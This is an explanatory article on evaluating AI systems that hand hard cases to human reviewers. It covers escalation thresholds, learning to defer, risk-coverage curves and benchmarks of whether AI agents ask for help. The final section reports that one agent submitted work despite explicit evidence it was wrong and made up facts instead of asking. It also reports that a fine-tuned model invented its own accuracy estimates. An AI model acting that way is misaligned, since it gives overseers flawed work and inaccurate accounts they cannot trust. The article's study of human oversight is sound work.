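# Evaluating AI systems whose safety depends on sending hard cases to humans

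## Why testing the model alone is not enough

Many AI systems decide easy cases themselves and pass hard ones to a human, and the people who build or buy these systems often call them safe for that reason. To *escalate* a case means to pass it to a person, the *reviewer*, instead of deciding it automatically. The technical literature also uses the word "defer", and *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) calls its method "learning to defer".

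In some of the designs compared in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), software clears the mammograms with the lowest risk scores and radiologists read the rest. A Waymo driverless car can request information from a remote assistant and may use or reject the advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In its original default mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

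### From the arriving case to the outcome

When a case arrives, such as a mammogram, a blocked lane, or a command that would delete files, the model produces an answer and, in many designs, a confidence score. A rule compares that score with the *escalation threshold* and escalates the case if the score is below it. If the score is above the threshold, the system acts on the model's answer and no person looks at the case. Such a case is a *kept case*. An escalated case waits until a reviewer is free, and the reviewer's judgement then settles the outcome (or, for the Waymo car, informs it). If no reviewer answers in time, the system needs a *fallback*, which might be to wait, to stop, or to act on the model's answer.

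A threshold of this kind depends on *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A well-calibrated system is right in 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. If it is right in only 60% of them, it handles cases that its designers meant to send to people.

*Coverage* is the share of cases that the system keeps rather than sends to a human, and the *escalation rate* is one minus coverage. Coverage varies widely between real systems. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed eleven studies of software that picks out normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, and found coverage from 15.0% to 99.8%.

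*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the same path for social media posts and shows how much of it the software controls. An algorithm decides whether to leave a new post up or remove it, whether to queue it for human review, and which waiting post the next free reviewer sees. Reviewers never choose their own cases. The model learns from their verdicts, but it gets none on the posts it did not send for review.

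An ordinary test of the model covers only the first part of this path. The tester runs the model on cases with known answers and counts the errors, but doesn't test the wait in the queue or the reviewer's judgment. Tests of AI agents have a similar gap. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) observe in *Act or Escalate?* that most of these tests measure speed, accuracy and cost savings, while the agent's choice between acting and escalating gets far less scrutiny. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the related complaint in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers measure an agent by its results on tasks and treat human oversight as separate from the quality of the system.

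### An invented example

Suppose that 10,000 cases, such as posts, scans or commands, arrive each day and that 100 of them are harmful. The AI keeps 7,000 cases and escalates 3,000. These numbers are invented. *Prevalence* is the share of cases in a group that are harmful or diseased, and *sensitivity* is the share of those harmful or diseased cases that a reader, or a whole system, catches.

| | Cases | Harmful | Prevalence | Caught if reviewers have 90% sensitivity | Caught if reviewers have 70% sensitivity |
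|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the AI | 7,000 | 7 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Escalated | 3,000 | 93 | 3.1% | 83.7 | 65.1 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 83.7 | 65.1 |

Testing the model alone gives the same impressive result for both of the last two columns. The AI sends 93 of the 100 harmful cases to a reviewer, and 99.9% of the cases it keeps are harmless. But the whole system catches 83.7% of the harmful cases with the better reviewers and 65.1% with the worse ones. The difference of almost 19 harmful cases a day comes entirely from the reviewers.

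Suppose that people reading all 10,000 cases, with no AI, would catch 85 harmful ones. To match them, reviewers must catch 85 of the 93 harmful cases that reach them, which takes a sensitivity of about 91.4%. Reviewers at 90% fall short, so detection is slightly worse with this AI than without it. The AI does save work, because people no longer spend 1 minute on each easy case. The 3,000 escalated cases still take 4 minutes each, which adds up to 12,000 minutes, or 200 hours of human attention a day. Whether the saving is worth 1.3 more missed cases is debatable, but the model's test results alone aren't enough to decide.

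*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses 114,229 past mammograms, 864 of them from women diagnosed with cancer within a year, to simulate a program in which a model called Mirai rules out the low-risk images and radiologists read the rest. At one cut-off, Mirai cleared 75% of the images, and 99.74% of the cleared images were free of cancer. But the cleared images included 223 cancers, and radiologists in the original program, who read every image, had caught 141 of them. The images Mirai retained included 641 cancers, and the radiologists had caught 575 of those, for a total of 716. At this cut-off, the simulated program would catch fewer cancers than the original even if the radiologists missed nothing, because only 641 cancers would reach them.

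With a stricter cut-off, Mirai cleared 36% of the images, which included 49 cancers. The radiologists would have to catch 88% of the remaining 815 cancers to match the old total, but they had caught 84%. These radiologists read an ordinary mix of images and might perform differently on a pre-sorted one, so Bernstein and colleagues also modelled hypothetical cases in which radiologists find between 10% and 70% of the cancers they had missed among the images left to them. The looser cut-off would also have spared women without cancer 5,803 recalls. The analysis was meant to show how to choose a cut-off, not to judge Mirai.

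### The error formula

The general rule behind these sums is short. Let *c* be coverage, *e*<sub>K</sub> the error rate on kept cases and *e*<sub>R</sub> the reviewers' error rate on escalated cases. Then

total error = *c* × *e*<sub>K</sub> + (1 − *c*) × *e*<sub>R</sub>

In the invented example, counting only missed harm, the cases the model keeps contribute 0.7 × 0.1%, or 0.07%, to the total error rate. Reviewers with 90% sensitivity miss 9.3 of their 3,000 cases, or 0.31%, which adds 0.3 × 0.31%, or 0.093%. The total is 0.163%, or 16.3 missed cases in 10,000. With 70% sensitivity, the total is 0.349%. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) uses the term "system error" for the error rate of the human-AI team. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version, with separate loss measures for the model's mistakes and the human's,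 so the two can be weighted differently.

The percentages are small because harm is rare. Even a system that approved every case would have a total error of 1% by this count, so sensitivity is usually more informative. False alarms need to be counted separately, because a reviewer who flagged all 3,000 escalated cases would have perfect sensitivity without distinguishing harmful cases from harmless ones.

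The reviewers' error rate in the formula has to come from escalated cases. Using a radiologist's score on an ordinary mix of scans would distort the result, because escalated cases are harder than average and, in the example, harm is about three times as common among them. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the system chooses which cases people see and those cases differ from the rest. For the same reason, a designer cannot change coverage alone. Raising the escalation threshold moves middling cases from the AI to the reviewers, which changes both error rates.

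The formula also leaves out the harm caused by delay. In the model of Lykouris and Weng, a harmful post does damage in every period that it stays up, so a correct verdict can still come too late to help much. The system is partly responsible for the delay, since each post it sends for review lengthens the queue for the posts behind it. Their algorithm therefore escalates a post only when the expected loss from leaving it to the AI exceeds the estimated loss from the extra congestion. Self-driving cars can also have to wait for answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, a spike in requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights led to slow replies.

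### Five premises

Someone who calls a system safe because it escalates hard cases is relying on five premises:

1. The system recognises hard cases and sends them to a reviewer.
2. Its decisions on the cases it keeps are safe.
3. Reviewers judge the escalated cases well.
4. A reviewer is available in time, at a cost people can bear.
5. The whole does better than the available alternative.

A test of the model gives evidence about the first two premises. These are distinct, because a system can escalate every case it is unsure about and still keep some on which it is confident and wrong. The number of harmful cases also depends on how many the system keeps. An error rate of 0.1% means 7 harmful cases a day if it keeps 7,000, and 7,000 a day if it keeps 7 million.

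People often accept the third premise because they assume that a hard case becomes easier once a human has it. Leitão (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, points out that people may be just as inaccurate as the model on the cases where the model is least certain. If so, it would be better to send them cases where they are more accurate than the model. In a medical example from Madras and colleagues, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes possible ones to a doctor, who is even worse at detecting them. It would be better for the model to decide these cases despite its uncertainty.

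Madras and colleagues also proved that a designer can safely ignore this problem if the reviewer's loss is the same on every case. Learning to defer is then equivalent to an older method, rejection learning, which gives the model a fixed penalty for every case it passes on, whoever receives it. Few human reviewers meet that condition, and Madras and colleagues concluded that developers should train and evaluate the whole pipeline.

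Evaluators can test reviewers directly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known-bad outputs into the stream of requests for approval and counting how many the overseers catch. For cases drawn from past activity, it suggests establishing the right answer with ample time and resources, then comparing it with what overseers catch under a normal workload. As Mitchell and colleagues put it, the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight, so these tests seem a much better guide than an organisation chart that includes a human reviewer.

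The fourth premise concerns *capacity*, the number of escalated cases that the available people can handle well in a given time, and *burden*, the work, strain and responsibility that escalation places on them. Capacity includes only cases handled well, because people can approve almost any number of requests if they stop reading them. The constraint is severe at large scale. According to figures cited by Lykouris and Weng, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer per month. Yet, as Leitão complains, research on learning to defer has mostly focused on finding the best decision-maker for each case without considering whether that person has time.

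When human reviewers run out of capacity, the fallback takes over, so it needs its own test. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists three responses to overload: slow the system down, pause low-priority agents, or add reviewers. Letting the model decide avoids the delays and extra reviewers, but can be much worse. Developers who use learning to defer often train the model together with the escalation rule, so that the model specialises in the cases it will keep. Leitão warns that such a model is useless on the cases it was likely to pass on, which it would have to decide if reviewers were unavailable. A fallback can also return decisions to people. Claude Code's newer mode, in which an automated check replaces most prompts, returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

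The fifth premise requires a comparison, and the invented system with 90% reviewers fails it on detection, even though an inspector who checked each part separately might well pass them all. One demanding standard is *complementarity*, which means that a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. A system can fall short of that and still be worth having, for instance when there are too few people to read everything and the alternative is no human review. Palomba and colleagues add that the team's final accuracy, the usual measure in this research, does not show what escalation contributed. To determine that, an evaluator also needs to know what the model would have answered on the cases it sent to humans.

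Medical device regulators have accepted part of this argument. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), from the international regulators' forum IMDRF, calls for assessing the human-AI team in the setting where it will work, "rather than just the device in isolation", with attention to users' skills and to overreliance. This principle does not specify what the team's performance should be compared with.

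## How a system decides which cases to send

The simplest rule for deciding which cases to send to a human dates from 1970 and compares the expected harm from a mistake with the burden of a review. It needs only the model's confidence and two numbers, one for how harmful a mistake is and one for how burdensome a review is. It also assumes that the reviewer will get the case right, and much of the later research tries to do without that assumption.

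### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right, *c*<sub>w</sub> the cost of a wrong decision and *c*<sub>l</sub> the cost of a review (the *l* stands for labour). If the system acts on the model's answer, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*<sub>w</sub>. Escalating costs *c*<sub>l</sub> whatever the answer turns out to be. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

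(1 − *p*) × *c*<sub>w</sub> > *c*<sub>l</sub>

Dividing both sides by *c*<sub>w</sub> and rearranging gives

*p* < 1 − *c*<sub>l</sub>/*c*<sub>w</sub>

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju apply the rule to AI agents and prove that, if the model's confidence is calibrated, only this threshold minimises expected cost.

Suppose a review costs $5 and a wrong decision costs $20, a ratio of 4. The threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, acting on it has an expected cost of $6, so the system should send the case for a $5 review. At 80%, the expected cost is $4, and the system should act. If a wrong decision costs $250 instead, the ratio is 50 and the threshold rises to 98%. Acting on an answer that is 97% likely to be right then has an expected cost of $7.50, so the system should escalate it.

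If the system's confidence is calibrated, the threshold limits the risk on each kept case, not just the average risk. With a 98% threshold, no kept case has more than a 2% chance of being wrong, and most have less, so the error rate on kept cases as a group will be below 2%.

Suppose the model's stated confidence is too high by a constant amount *μ*. The system then escalates when *p* + *μ* is below the threshold, or equivalently when *p* is below the threshold minus *μ*. With ten points of overconfidence, a threshold of 75% works like one of 65%, and a threshold of 98% works like one of 88%. The worst cases that the system wrongly keeps are those just above the effective threshold, and each costs *μ* × *c*<sub>w</sub> more than a review would have. That extra cost is $2 at the 75% threshold, where a mistake costs $20, and $25, the price of five reviews, at the 98% threshold, where a mistake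 costs $250.

Underconfidence wastes reviews instead. If a system underestimates its chance of being right by ten percentage points, a 75% threshold acts like an 85% threshold. A 98% threshold acts like 108%, which no case can reach, so the system escalates everything. A designer who knew the size of a constant bias could cancel it by moving the threshold by the same amount. This fails when the bias differs between kinds of cases, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found with language models.

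### Chow's reject option

C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) set out the general rule for a machine that can "reject" a case, or decline to classify it, for a fixed penalty. If that penalty is a fraction *c* of the penalty for an error, the machine should reject a case whenever its best answer has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. With *c* equal to *c*<sub>l</sub>/*c*<sub>w</sub>, this is the threshold derived above.

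For a yes-or-no question, the rule produces two cut-offs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection penalty of 0.2. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers "no" if it is below 20%, and rejects everything in between. Probabilities of 88% and 96% both lead to "yes", so the model's confidence has to be accurate near the cut-offs, but errors elsewhere do no harm unless they move a case across one. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that the penalty for a rejection should be at most half the penalty for an error. Above that, guessing is better than rejecting, because a coin toss answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time.

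Chow also worked out how much each rejection reduces errors. Suppose a machine answers whenever its chance of error is below 40%, and its designer lowers that limit slightly. The newly rejected cases each had about a 40% chance of error, so rejecting 100 of them removes about 40 errors. Once the limit is down to 2%, rejecting another 100 cases removes only about 2. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes this as a trade-off with diminishing returns. These calculations assume that rejecting a case removes any chance of error, but in a working system someone still has to decide the case and may decide it wrongly.

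### Error plotted against coverage

Researchers usually show the trade-off with a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate on kept cases against coverage, the share of cases kept. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains, a tester sorts the test cases by the system's confidence, from highest to lowest, then plots the error rate for the top case, the top two, the top three and so on.

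At the right-hand end, the model keeps every case, and the curve shows its ordinary error rate. The threshold rises toward the left. If the confidence score is good, the model's mistakes are near the bottom of the ranking, and the curve drops quickly as those cases are sent to humans.

In a hypothetical test of ten cases, two models each get three wrong. Model A's mistakes are sixth, ninth and tenth in its confidence ranking, while Model B's are first, ninth and tenth.

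| Coverage | Model A's error on kept cases | Model B's error on kept cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% (3 of 10) | 30% (3 of 10) |
| 80% | 12.5% (1 of 8) | 12.5% (1 of 8) |
| 60% | 16.7% (1 of 6) | 16.7% (1 of 6) |
| 50% | 0% (0 of 5) | 20% (1 of 5) |
| 10% | 0% (0 of 1) | 100% (1 of 1) |

The two models are equally accurate overall, but a buyer who wants an error rate below 10% on kept cases can let model A keep half of all cases. Model B cannot meet that standard at any threshold, because it gets its highest-confidence case wrong.

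Researchers often reduce the curve to a single score by taking the area under it, which is the average error rate across all levels of coverage. Model A scores 9.6% and model B 32.4%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that this score gives a single confident mistake far too much weight, and proposes dividing the errors on kept cases by the total number of cases instead. With that change, model A scores 8% and model B 13%. The revised quantity is coverage times the error rate on kept cases, which is the first term of the error formula, so it is more useful for assessing a whole system.

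The error rate on kept cases does not always fall as the threshold rises. In the table, both models' error rates increase when a higher threshold cuts coverage from 80% to 60%. Doku (2026) shows in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on kept cases if and only if average accuracy within any band of confidence is no higher than average accuracy above that band.

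With ten cases, chance alone can violate the condition. Doku also found violations in a large collection of film ratings when the test ratings were later than the training ratings. A confidence score based on the number of past ratings violated the condition three times, as often as setting cases aside at random, probably because a long record of old ratings is a poor guide once tastes have changed. Scores based on disagreement between models, or on how recent the data were, reduced the violations to one or two.

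Even a smooth curve only ranks models by how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it includes no information about the reviewers. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, 2024) points out that choosing the lowest error rate on the curve would mean escalating nearly every case, because the error rate on kept cases is lowest when hardly any are left. The area under the curve also gives every level of coverage equal weight. A hospital whose doctors can review 30% of cases has no use for the part of the curve below 70% coverage, yet a model can rank first because of its performance there.

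### Learning to defer

Learning to defer brings the reviewer's mistakes into the rule. Madras and colleagues trained a model to minimise the sum of its own loss on the cases it keeps and the reviewer's loss on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the objective in terms of simple errors. For a case *x* with true answer *y*, let *h*(*x*) be the model's answer and *m* the reviewer's. Let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the system escalates the case and 0 if it keeps it. The aim is to choose *h* and *r* so as to minimise

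*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ **1**{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} × **1**{*r*(*x*) = 0} + **1**{*m* ≠ *y*} × **1**{*r*(*x*) = 1} ]

Each **1**{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 when it is false. E is the average over cases. The two products correspond to the error formula's two terms, one for kept cases and one for escalated cases.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best rule escalates a case when the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right about it. They add that a designer can include a price for each review. If *q* is the probability that the reviewer is right, the system should then escalate when (1 − *p*) × *c*<sub>w</sub> is greater than (1 − *q*) × *c*<sub>w</sub> + *c*<sub>l</sub>, which simplifies to

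*q* − *p* > *c*<sub>l</sub>/*c*<sub>w</sub>

If the reviewer is always right, *q* is 1 and the formula reduces to the cost rule. Otherwise, the decision depends on how much more likely the reviewer is than the model to be right. To justify sending a case, this difference must be more than 25 percentage points at a cost ratio of 4, and more than 2 points at a ratio of 50.

Three invented cases show the difference at a cost ratio of 4.

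| Case | Model right | Reviewer right | Reviewer's advantage | Cost rule (75% threshold) | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | −10 points | Escalate | Keep |
| 2 | 70% | 97% | +27 points | Escalate | Escalate |
| 3 | 95% | 97% | +2 points | Keep | Keep |

The model is least confident about case 1, but the reviewer does even worse on it, so the model should decide it. The cost rule uses two reviews and leaves 0.58 expected errors (0.50 + 0.03 + 0.05), while learning to defer uses one review and leaves 0.48. If only one review were available and the system used it on case 1 because the model is least confident there, the expected errors would rise to 0.85, because the model would then decide case 2.

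Madras and colleagues tested the idea on records of criminal defendants, where the task was to predict who would reoffend. In place of a human reviewer, they used a second model that had information the first model lacked. They made this reviewer less reliable on defendants of below-average age by flipping its answers for them with 30% probability. Overall, the reviewer was less accurate than the first model. The trained system learned to escalate fewer of the younger defendants' cases and more of the older ones', and the best combinations were more accurate than either model alone. A system that considered only its own confidence gained much less from escalation, because it could not account for the reviewer's errors on younger defendants.

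Mozannar and Sontag's training method adds "escalate" to the model's possible answers. During training, the model gets credit for that answer whenever the reviewer was right. They tested the method on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with a reviewer simulated from real people's labels that was 95.2% accurate. The model classified 52% of the images itself, with 99.2% accuracy, and the combined system was 96.3% accurate overall. An alternative system, which estimated the model's confidence and the reviewer's separately and compared the two, sent fewer images to the reviewer, with the model classifying 79% itself, but was 95.1% accurate overall, no better than the reviewer alone.

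The benefit was about one percentage point over having the person label everything, far less than a reader would assume from the 99.2% alone. The published averages also imply that the reviewer was right on only about 93% of the escalated images, two points below the reviewer's overall accuracy.

Measuring only total error can miss other problems, such as unfairness between groups. In a further experiment, Mozannar and Sontag used tweets, some of them in African-American English, and a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups. They measured how much more often each decision-maker wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as hateful or offensive than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the model alone and 0.03 for the reviewer alone. When the system compared confidence scores to decide who judged each tweet, its overall gap was 0.449, about twice the model's.

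Learning to defer also needs data that few organisations have. Leitão explains that the standard method requires the reviewer's answer on every training case, but a fraud team, for example, has answers only on the purchases that its current system escalated. Those purchases are not a random sample, so extrapolating from them to fill in the missing answers is unreliable. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method for systems with several experts, who may be people or other models. The method matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the usual queries to experts. It still has to choose which experts to ask about which cases, so a log of past escalations would not be enough.

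### Too many referrals in an ultrasound study

Konuk and colleagues measured how total error changes as a system refers more cases to real doctors. They used 17,119 ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. Sixty-six doctors, half of them with more than five years' experience, had assessed the examinations, about 14 doctors for each. Laboratory analysis of the tissue supplied the correct diagnoses.

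Because every case had so many readings, the researchers could calculate the total error for any division of cases between the model and the doctors. They plotted this error against coverage, the share of cases the model handles. The curve shows the model's error rate at 100% coverage and the doctors' at 0%. A random confidence score would produce a straight line between these two points, while a useful score makes the curve dip below both.

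The curves did dip, then rose as the model referred more cases. Early referrals helped because doctors were more accurate than the model where its confidence was low, but later referrals sent them high-confidence cases, on which the model was more accurate. Konuk and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" of human involvement, beyond which additional referrals harm performance. On images from types of ultrasound machine absent from the training data, the combined system used 75% less of the doctors' time and scored about 4% higher than either the doctors or the model on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

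The best level of coverage varied a great deal. In familiar hospitals, one method of estimating confidence worked best at 60% coverage and another at 95%. In unfamiliar hospitals and on unfamiliar machines, the best results required more referrals, and Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not work in new settings.

The study also shows how the ordinary error-coverage curve can mislead a buyer. In familiar hospitals, temperature scaling, a simple method of adjusting stated confidence, ranked fourth of seven methods on the area under that curve. But it had the best peak performance when combined with doctors, although the differences between methods were small.

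These peaks are probably somewhat optimistic. The test in familiar hospitals covered only 278 patients, and for each model the researchers reported the confidence measure with the lowest total error at any threshold. A hospital would have to choose its threshold in advance. The calculation also assumes that doctors would judge the referred cases as well on their own as they had in the original mix.

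### What later work has relaxed

The oldest concern about the cost rule is calibration. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the model's probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. Separate thresholds can correct for the constant bias *μ* when it differs between classes. If a model is ten points overconfident when it answers "harmless" and well calibrated when it answers "harmful", a designer can raise the threshold for "harmless" by ten points and leave the other alone. The designer first needs labelled cases of each kind to measure the biases.

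*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns how the model's confidence relates to its accuracy while operating. As in content moderation, the system finds out the right answer only for cases it escalates. If a few early reviews at some confidence level happen to overstate the model's accuracy, the system may stop escalating cases at that level and never collect the evidence that would correct the estimate. The algorithm therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy and escalates freely until enough reviews have come back.

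The same work replaces the fixed review cost *c*<sub>l</sub> in the threshold formula, 1 − *c*<sub>l</sub>/*c*<sub>w</sub>, with the cost of adding one more case to the current queue, a congestion cost like the one in Lykouris and Weng's model. As the queue grows, the threshold falls, and the system keeps answers that it would have escalated when the queue was shorter. A review cost that differs between cases, perhaps because some scans take longer to read, is simpler to handle. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the threshold as 1 − *c*(*x*), where *c*(*x*) is the review cost for case *x*.

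Learning to defer allows for a reviewer who makes mistakes, but the standard version assumes that the reviewer's accuracy on a given kind of case never changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lets it vary over time, for example as a reviewer tires, and bases each decision partly on the reviewer's recent results. The system has those results only for cases that it escalated and someone later checked.

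Saketos and colleagues still assume that experts always give the right answer, and the objective that Mou and colleagues minimise counts errors but not reviews. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) comes closer to a working system, because its method learns how accurate each agent is on different kinds of case while respecting long-run limits on each agent's workload.

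Someone still has to supply the cost of a wrong decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they treat both costs as known and fixed, and that either may be uncertain in practice. People could easily disagree by a factor of two about the cost of a missed cancer or a deleted database. Doubling the cost ratio from 50 to 100 raises the confidence threshold from 98% to 99%, an increase that one percentage point of overconfidence would cancel out.

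## Whether AI agents know when to ask

The escalation rules described so far compare a confidence score with a threshold set by a designer. An AI agent built on a language model often has neither. It reads an instruction, runs commands or edits files to carry it out, and at each step either continues or stops to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that every action the agent takes involves an implicit decision not to escalate. The developers may never have measured the threshold behind those decisions, so whoever deploys the agent has to find it by experiment.

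### Eight models and their implicit thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran such an experiment on eight models, two from each of four families. They drew the cases from records of human decisions: whether a hotel guest kept or cancelled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each case has two possible answers, and the recorded one counts as correct.

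In each trial, the model first predicted the answer and gave a one-sentence reason, then saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. Most prompts included a statistical hint, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers knew how reliable each hint was, so they could plot each model's escalation rate against accuracy and fit a straight line. They defined the model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation.

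All eight models escalated less as accuracy rose, but their thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%. A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if it were always right. The last column below applies the cost rule in reverse to give the ratio of the cost of a mistake to the cost of a review at which the model's threshold would be right.

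| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

Neither size nor family predicts the threshold. The larger GPT-5 model's threshold is 38 points lower than the smaller one's, while the larger Qwen model's is 25 points higher than its smaller counterpart's. If a company replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions, it would go from an agent suited to tasks where a mistake costs eleven times as much as a review to one suited to tasks where a mistake costs twice as much.

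The researchers also removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its implied estimate of its own accuracy. For example, if a model escalated 30% of cases both without a hint and with a hint that was 85% reliable, they would put that estimate at 85%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations (66%) of model and case type.

GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its implied accuracy was up to 38 percentage points too low on loan applications and up to 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments, so no single correction to its threshold would fix both. The method is indirect, since it assumes that a model uses its own estimate of its accuracy the same way it uses a reliability figure in the prompt.

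### Telling a model what mistakes cost

The prompts in those trials did not mention costs, so a high or low threshold was not in itself a mistake. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that implementing a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. They counted how often each model chose correctly by that standard, with and without the cost information and with and without extended reasoning.

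| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost information only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extended reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help Qwen because it made the model's predictions more accurate but also made Qwen escalate less. With both changes, Qwen still made the wrong choice about one time in five, and GPT-5-mini about one time in eight.

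Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to copy the accuracy from the hint and work through the cost rule in writing before deciding. The trained model made the right choice in 98.3% to 100% of trials on every dataset, including the film ratings, which it had not been trained on.

When the researchers removed the hint, the figure dropped to about 84%. The model still followed the procedure and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually choosing a number between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so any number in that range leads to escalation and making it up does no harm. But at a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, and the model made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

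The training therefore taught the model to apply the cost rule, but not to judge how likely it was to be right. For routine decisions such as loans, an organisation could measure the model's accuracy on each type of case and put the figure in the prompt. A programming agent with an unfamiliar task has no such record of its accuracy.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

An agent can also be unsure what its user wants, which statistics about past cases cannot resolve. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built a test of this, *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, from 300 tasks, half programming and half database queries. They took tasks that leading models could already do and created three to five information gaps in each, 1,131 in all.

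In 42% of the gaps, information is missing, as in a query that asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request to filter for countries in the Middle East, and 22% are contradictory, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones. Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill with a common default. As a check, the tasks had to have a pass rate of 5% or less when agents did not ask.

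Agents discover most of the gaps only after starting work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it had access to the database, compared with 11% when it had only the written question.

The agent sends its questions to a simulated human. A second language model compares each question with the list of gaps for that task. If the question targets a listed gap, the agent receives the stored answer. Otherwise it receives the words "irrelevant question".

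Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and *recall* is the share of the gaps that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. An ordinary average would give 44%, so the harmonic mean makes it much harder to score well by asking about everything.

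The table gives the results for the first four models. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts is correct.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, may ask | Ask-F1 | Programming, full information | Programming, may ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
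| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

These pass rates understate how well the agents ask, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. If Opus had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would find all four at least once about 36% of the time, close to the 39.3% in the table.

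The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and asked between one and two questions per task. In one case, GPT-5.4 wrote a query using a column that, according to the notes supplied with the database, did not exist. Opus asked more but did not always act on the problems it noticed. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 of its database failures in which it had pursued the wrong goal or made something up even though it could have asked. In eight of them, it submitted its work despite explicit evidence that the work was wrong.

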